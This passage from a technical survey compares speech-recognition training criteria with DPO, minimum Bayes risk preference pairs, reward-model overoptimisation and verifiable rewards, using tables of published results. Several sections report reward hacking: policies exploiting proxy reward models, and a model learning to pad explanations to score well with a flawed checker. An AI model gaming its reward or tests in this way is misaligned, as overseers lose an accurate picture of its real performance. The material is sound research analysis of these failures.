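DPO can also use the correct transcript as the chosen response. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (Nguyen, Won and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for speech that switches between English and Mandarin. Models asked to transcribe such speech often translate part of it, drop one language or repeat themselves. For about 100,000 recordings (570 hours), a text model produced each rejected response by translating all or part of the correct transcript into the other language.

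The table shows the error rate, counted in words for English and characters for Chinese, before and after DPO. The training data included no recordings from the conversations in Singapore and Malaysia. The joined clips are English and Chinese recordings placed end to end, as in most of the training data.

| Test speech | MERaLiON-2-3B | Phi-4-multimodal | Qwen2-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, mainly Mandarin | 25.8% → 25.6% | 52.0% → 46.6% | 72.9% → 58.3% |
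| Conversations, mainly English | 32.4% → 31.8% | 70.0% → 61.1% | 95.1% → 85.5% |
| Dialogues like the training data | 25.4% → 22.6% | 49.6% → 10.7% | 38.9% → 31.4% |
| Joined clips | 32.0% → 30.4% | 71.0% → 7.4% | 44.7% → 42.1% |

MERaLiON, which had already been trained on a lot of code-switched speech, improved least on the new conversations. Training greatly reduced Phi-4's errors on joined clips, but cut its errors on real conversations by only about a tenth. Before training, Phi-4 often translated or repeated itself, and it probably learned mostly to transcribe each language as spoken.

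Unlike the similar-sounding competitors in a lattice, a Chinese translation of an English phrase sounds nothing like the recording. Rejecting the translation teaches the model which task to perform. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic rejections may differ from the models' real mistakes.

They report no fine-tuning on the correct transcripts alone, and no MWER or MMI run, so we don't know how much the rejected translations contributed. Fun-ASR addresses the same fault by penalizing output in the wrong language in the model's own samples. When they trained all of Qwen2-Audio's parameters, its output kept degenerating into repetition, so they had to train a small set of added parameters instead.

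### Preference pairs from minimum Bayes risk

A risk criterion from speech recognition can also decide which response to prefer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Goel and Byrne applied to speech in 2000, outputs the hypothesis with the lowest expected error when the model's other hypotheses stand in for the unknown correct answer. For a set $H$ of sampled outputs, the score of $y$ is

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} L(y', y),$$

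where $L$ measures how much two outputs differ. Suppose the samples are "bat flew away", "bat flew off", "bat flies away" and "cat ran home", and $L$ counts differing words. Their average differences are 1.25, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.25, so MBR picks "bat flew away". MWER, by contrast, compares every hypothesis with the correct transcript.

MBR decoding is slow because it needs many samples and compares them all with one another. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2023), Yang, Chen and colleagues in Byrne's group at Cambridge used DPO to train models to prefer the translations that MBR ranks higher. They sampled 8 to 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ models with 7.1 billion parameters, ranked them by MBR, and built pairs from the ranking, usually the best against the middle one and the middle one against the worst. Building the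 pairs used no human translations.

The table gives Chinese-to-English results on two neural metrics, BLEURT and COMET. BLEURT also ranked the training pairs, so COMET is the more independent check.

| Model | Ordinary search | MBR decoding, 32 samples | DPO, then ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 59.6 / 76.5 | 62.5 / 77.2 | 62.3 / 77.9 |
| BLOOMZ-mt, trained for translation | 60.3 / 77.0 | 63.4 / 78.3 | 63.9 / 78.7 |
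| BLOOMZ-mt, fine-tuned on human translations | 64.3 / 79.4 | 66.8 / 80.4 | 66.0 / 80.8 |

DPO roughly matched the quality of MBR decoding at the speed of ordinary search, and it still helped after supervised fine-tuning. On French to English, however, it lowered the fine-tuned model's COMET score from 86.6 to 83.4. MBR decoding had raised COMET by only 0.3 there, so its ranking of translations contained little useful information.

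The regularisation had to be strong. With $\beta = 0.1$, BLOOMZ-mt's BLEURT score rose to 64.5, but COMET fell to 71.3 and BLEU dropped from 16.4 to 9.9 because the translations became repetitive. With $\beta = 0.7$, BLEURT and COMET improved and BLEU held steady. Choosing $\beta$ by BLEURT alone, the metric behind the preferences, would have selected the worse model. With 32 samples, pairing neighbours in the ranking gave a BLEURT score of 60.4, almost the same as no training, while pairing the best with the worst gave 63.9.

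Yang and colleagues' results support MBR as a source of preferences, but they don't show that DPO is the best way to use those preferences, because Yang and colleagues did not also try training directly on expected error, as Edunov and colleagues had, or on the top-ranked translations alone. *Direct Preference Optimisation for Natural Language Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Khnaisser, 2024) extended the method to summarisation, question answering and question generation. DPO and KTO both improved the model's ordinary output on all three tasks, and DPO improved it more each time.

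The method may work less well for a strong recogniser, whose samples tend to share mistakes. When Novosad applied MBR decoding with the CTC model's own probabilities, WER did not improve significantly. Weighting the candidates with a separate text model lowered WER from 5.96% to 5.42%. As in Ling and Ye's experiments, the improvement came from linguistic knowledge that the recogniser lacked.

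## Limits of the comparison: transcripts are known answers, preferences are not

In speech recognition, human transcripts of the recordings serve as training labels and are also used to compute WER on the test set, so a recogniser that learns to reproduce them is learning nearly what the test measures. A preference label contains much less information. If two answers to the problem about Ana's pencils end in 28 and 26, when the correct answer is 30, a judge still has to pick one, and DPO then raises the score of one wrong answer relative to the other. An open-ended request has no known correct answer to check against, and the judge's choices are a proxy for a broader goal, such as helpfulness, that nobody measures directly.

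Preferences don't provide known answers as transcripts do, which is the main reason to doubt that the speech lessons transfer. Overfitting can therefore take two forms. In the first, the model does well on its training data and badly on new data, as unsmoothed MPE did. A held-out test set exposes this. In the second, the model scores well on new data by the proxy but does worse on the real goal. A larger test set scored by the same proxy would not reveal the problem.

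*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an imperfect reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly relative to each other, but it ranks the rare answer first when it is actually the worst. The table applies the formula behind DPO, which reweights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, to these numbers.

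| $\beta$ | Average reward | Average true quality | Probability of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 100% |

An imperfect proxy causes such a fall only when its errors favour particular outputs, because optimisation makes those outputs more likely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy adding the same constant to every score still ranks all outputs correctly.

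### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and PPO changes the model itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

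$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples. Drawing 60,000 samples would lose a third of the peak gain. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a test in advance, since Gao and colleagues chose it from results with up to 1,000 samples and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

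They print the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy did not select the right answer, a sponge, once it had more samples to choose from. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it was a flawed stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this second gap, between the labels and what people want.

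Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent overoptimisation. The penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but the gold score at that distance was no better. So the penalty worked like early stopping, much as the H-criterion did for MMI. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### The same curve without a reward model

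DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can also improve and then worsen. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model, though IPO was less prone to this. With weak constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best about a quarter of the way through the first pass, after roughly 23,000 pairs. The decline began before they had seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain it.

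Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking the pairs predicted win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the many solutions that the loss allows, some of which give high probability to responses outside the data. Their experiment can't separate this effect from exploitation of flaws in the human labels. They also found that win rates at first improved while the chosen responses lost probability, and declined only later, so likelihood displacement alone is not a sign that training has gone too far.

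### One set of candidates, three rankings

Speech technology has its own proxies, and one 2026 experiment isolates their effect by keeping the training procedure the same. *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* draws 16 candidates from its voice-isolation model for each mixture of two speakers, ranks them, and pairs the best with the worst. It compares rankings based on DNSMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate the sound; the WER of a Whisper recogniser on each candidate; and similarity to a clean recording according to WavLM, a network pretrained on speech.

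| Ranking | $\beta$ and checkpoint | Predicted sound quality | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 3.12 | 12.9% |
| DNSMOS | 0.9, first | 3.26 | 16.1% |
| DNSMOS | 0.9, third | 3.22 | 31.6% |
| DNSMOS | 0.3, third | 1.42 | 81.3% |
| WER | 0.9, third | 3.11 | 13.1% |
| WavLM similarity | 0.9, first | 3.12 | 12.3% |

With $\beta = 0.9$, ranking by DNSMOS produced the second form of overfitting. Predicted quality rose while the model smoothed away the bursts of sound that identify consonants. With $\beta = 0.3$, predicted quality collapsed as well, so exploiting the metric can't fully explain that run.

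Ranking by WER, the test metric itself, did not lower WER. Perhaps too many candidates had the same number of errors but different WavLM similarity scores. But WavLM's advantage is small. The 12.3% is the best of 15 combinations of $\beta$ and checkpoint, and no other combination clearly beat the starting model.

Text-to-speech metrics can be just as misleading. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that NISQA, another predictor of sound quality, gave real recordings an average score of 4.07 and a synthesiser's output 4.36. Preference pairs ranked by NISQA would therefore often reject the real recording. Making good examples more probable did not reliably improve speech either. When the chosen responses came from a stronger synthesiser, DPO made them less probable but lowered WER from 3.87% to 3.27%. In another setup, a related loss made real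 recordings more probable, but WER rose from 9.50% to 11.78%.

Speech recognition has this problem too, though to a lesser degree than preference training. Held-out MMI was a misleading guide to WER in Sak and colleagues' experiments, some transcripts are wrong, and the Fun-ASR team needed rewards besides WER. But recognition researchers could always check their models against WER, a measure close to their goal, whereas preference researchers usually have to check one judge's opinion against another's.

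### Many right answers

In speech recognition, nearly every output other than the transcript is wrong, so adding competitors to the denominator is safe. If someone asks a language model for a bedtime story, another sample may be as good as the chosen one, and lowering its probability teaches the model an arbitrary distinction. This weakens the lesson from lattice-free MMI that a wider set of competitors helps. MPE's approach transfers better because it gives equally good outputs equal credit. This approach also suits mathematics, where a checker can accept every solution that ends in the right number.

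A recogniser can put all its probability on one transcript without harm, but a story-writing model that always tells the same story is less useful. Suppose the reference model gives two stories equal probability and the proxy scores one 0.05 higher. The formula behind DPO then sets the ratio of their probabilities to $\exp(0.05/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the split is 62% to 38%, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is 99.3% to 0.7%. A difference too small to matter to a reader can therefore nearly eliminate one of the stories. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes such mode collapse to weak regularisation and recommends a stronger KL penalty, but a stronger penalty also limits what the model can learn from large differences.

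Smoothing towards the correct transcript, as speech systems do, offers less protection here, because a likelihood term also takes probability from other good responses, as the maths-agent experiments suggested. A right-or-wrong reward avoids this problem in principle, because solutions with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under the same formula. But Lanchantin and colleagues' models still became much more concentrated when trained on mathematics. Loss of variety also hampers further training in both speech and text, as Novosad's near-identical candidates showed.

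### Few comparisons for a large model

Woodland and Povey's larger 18-hour model had roughly two frames of speech for each of its parameters, and it gained little from MMI. Rafailov and colleagues' largest model had 75,000 parameters for each preference pair, yet it held up best, while their smallest, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. If the speech pattern had carried over, the largest model should have overfitted fastest. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and found about the same amount of overoptimisation in both. The old warning against training large models discriminatively on little data therefore doesn't apply directly, presumably because pretraining has already determined most of what the parameters do.

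The amount of preference data still limits how far optimisation can safely go. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going through the same data four times did not help, but four times as much data did. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$:

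$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the useful budget by two-thirds and the gain by 29%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. They also selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a language model.

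I-smoothing follows the principle that more data justifies moving further from the likelihood estimate, and the rule applies that principle to a whole model. A $\beta$ copied from an experiment with 100,000 pairs may therefore be too small for one with 1,000.

### Search and sampling

A recogniser searches for the most probable transcript, while a language model usually samples its response. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and 60 wrong answers have 0.01 each. A search returns the right answer every time, but sampling returns a wrong one 60% of the time. Lattice generation can drop weak competitors like these with little effect on word error rate, but they cause all the errors when the model samples. This weakens the lesson from speech recognition that training should concentrate on the strongest competitors.

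The scale of the scores also matters when sampling. Doubling every log-probability doesn't change the result of a search, but in this example it would raise the chance of sampling the right answer to 96%. Users can get the same effect by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes sampling more like search but reduces variety.

Language models can also search with best-of-$n$ sampling, so errors in the proxy matter at test time too. Selecting the best of 1,000 samples corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.9, whereas reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore cannot be assumed safe for the other. Prabhavalkar and colleagues found a related mismatch in speech recognition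 when they trained on samples but tested with a search. For language models too, the outputs used in training should come from the procedure that the model will use afterwards.

### Verifiable rewards as the nearest thing to transcripts

In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards compares a final answer with an answer key, or runs generated code against unit tests, and gives a reward of one or zero. Because it has a known target, it is the form of language-model training closest to speech recognition. It resembles MWER and MPE more than it resembles MMI, because MMI needs a correct solution to train on and a checker can only recognise one.

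Checkers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one study, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based maths checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognised only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Unit tests make the opposite error of accepting wrong answers. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

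*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of what happens when a checker accepts wrong answers. In one, training tolerates the errors and any cheating comes from the base model. In the other, training amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting results by separating random errors from those a model can learn to trigger. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, the expected reward is

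$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the correct reward. Subtracting the group average removes the first term. With rates of 10% and 20%, the remaining signal is 70% of its full strength but still points in the right direction. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% reversed.

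Errors that the model can trigger are far more dangerous than errors it can't influence. When a checker in a controlled arithmetic task wrongly rewarded responses containing "python", accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Speech transcripts have no real equivalent, because typing errors in a transcript don't depend on the recogniser's output, so the recogniser can't learn to cause more of them.

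Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and the true reward measured whether it cited the relevant facts. One flawed checker rewarded any set of facts sufficient to determine the decision, without penalising irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three were enough. Its score from the flawed checker reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. The flawed checker did harm in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the amount varied.

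MPE would have penalised this padding because its accuracy measure subtracts inserted phones. A speech criterion that counted correct words but ignored insertions would have the same flaw as the checker.
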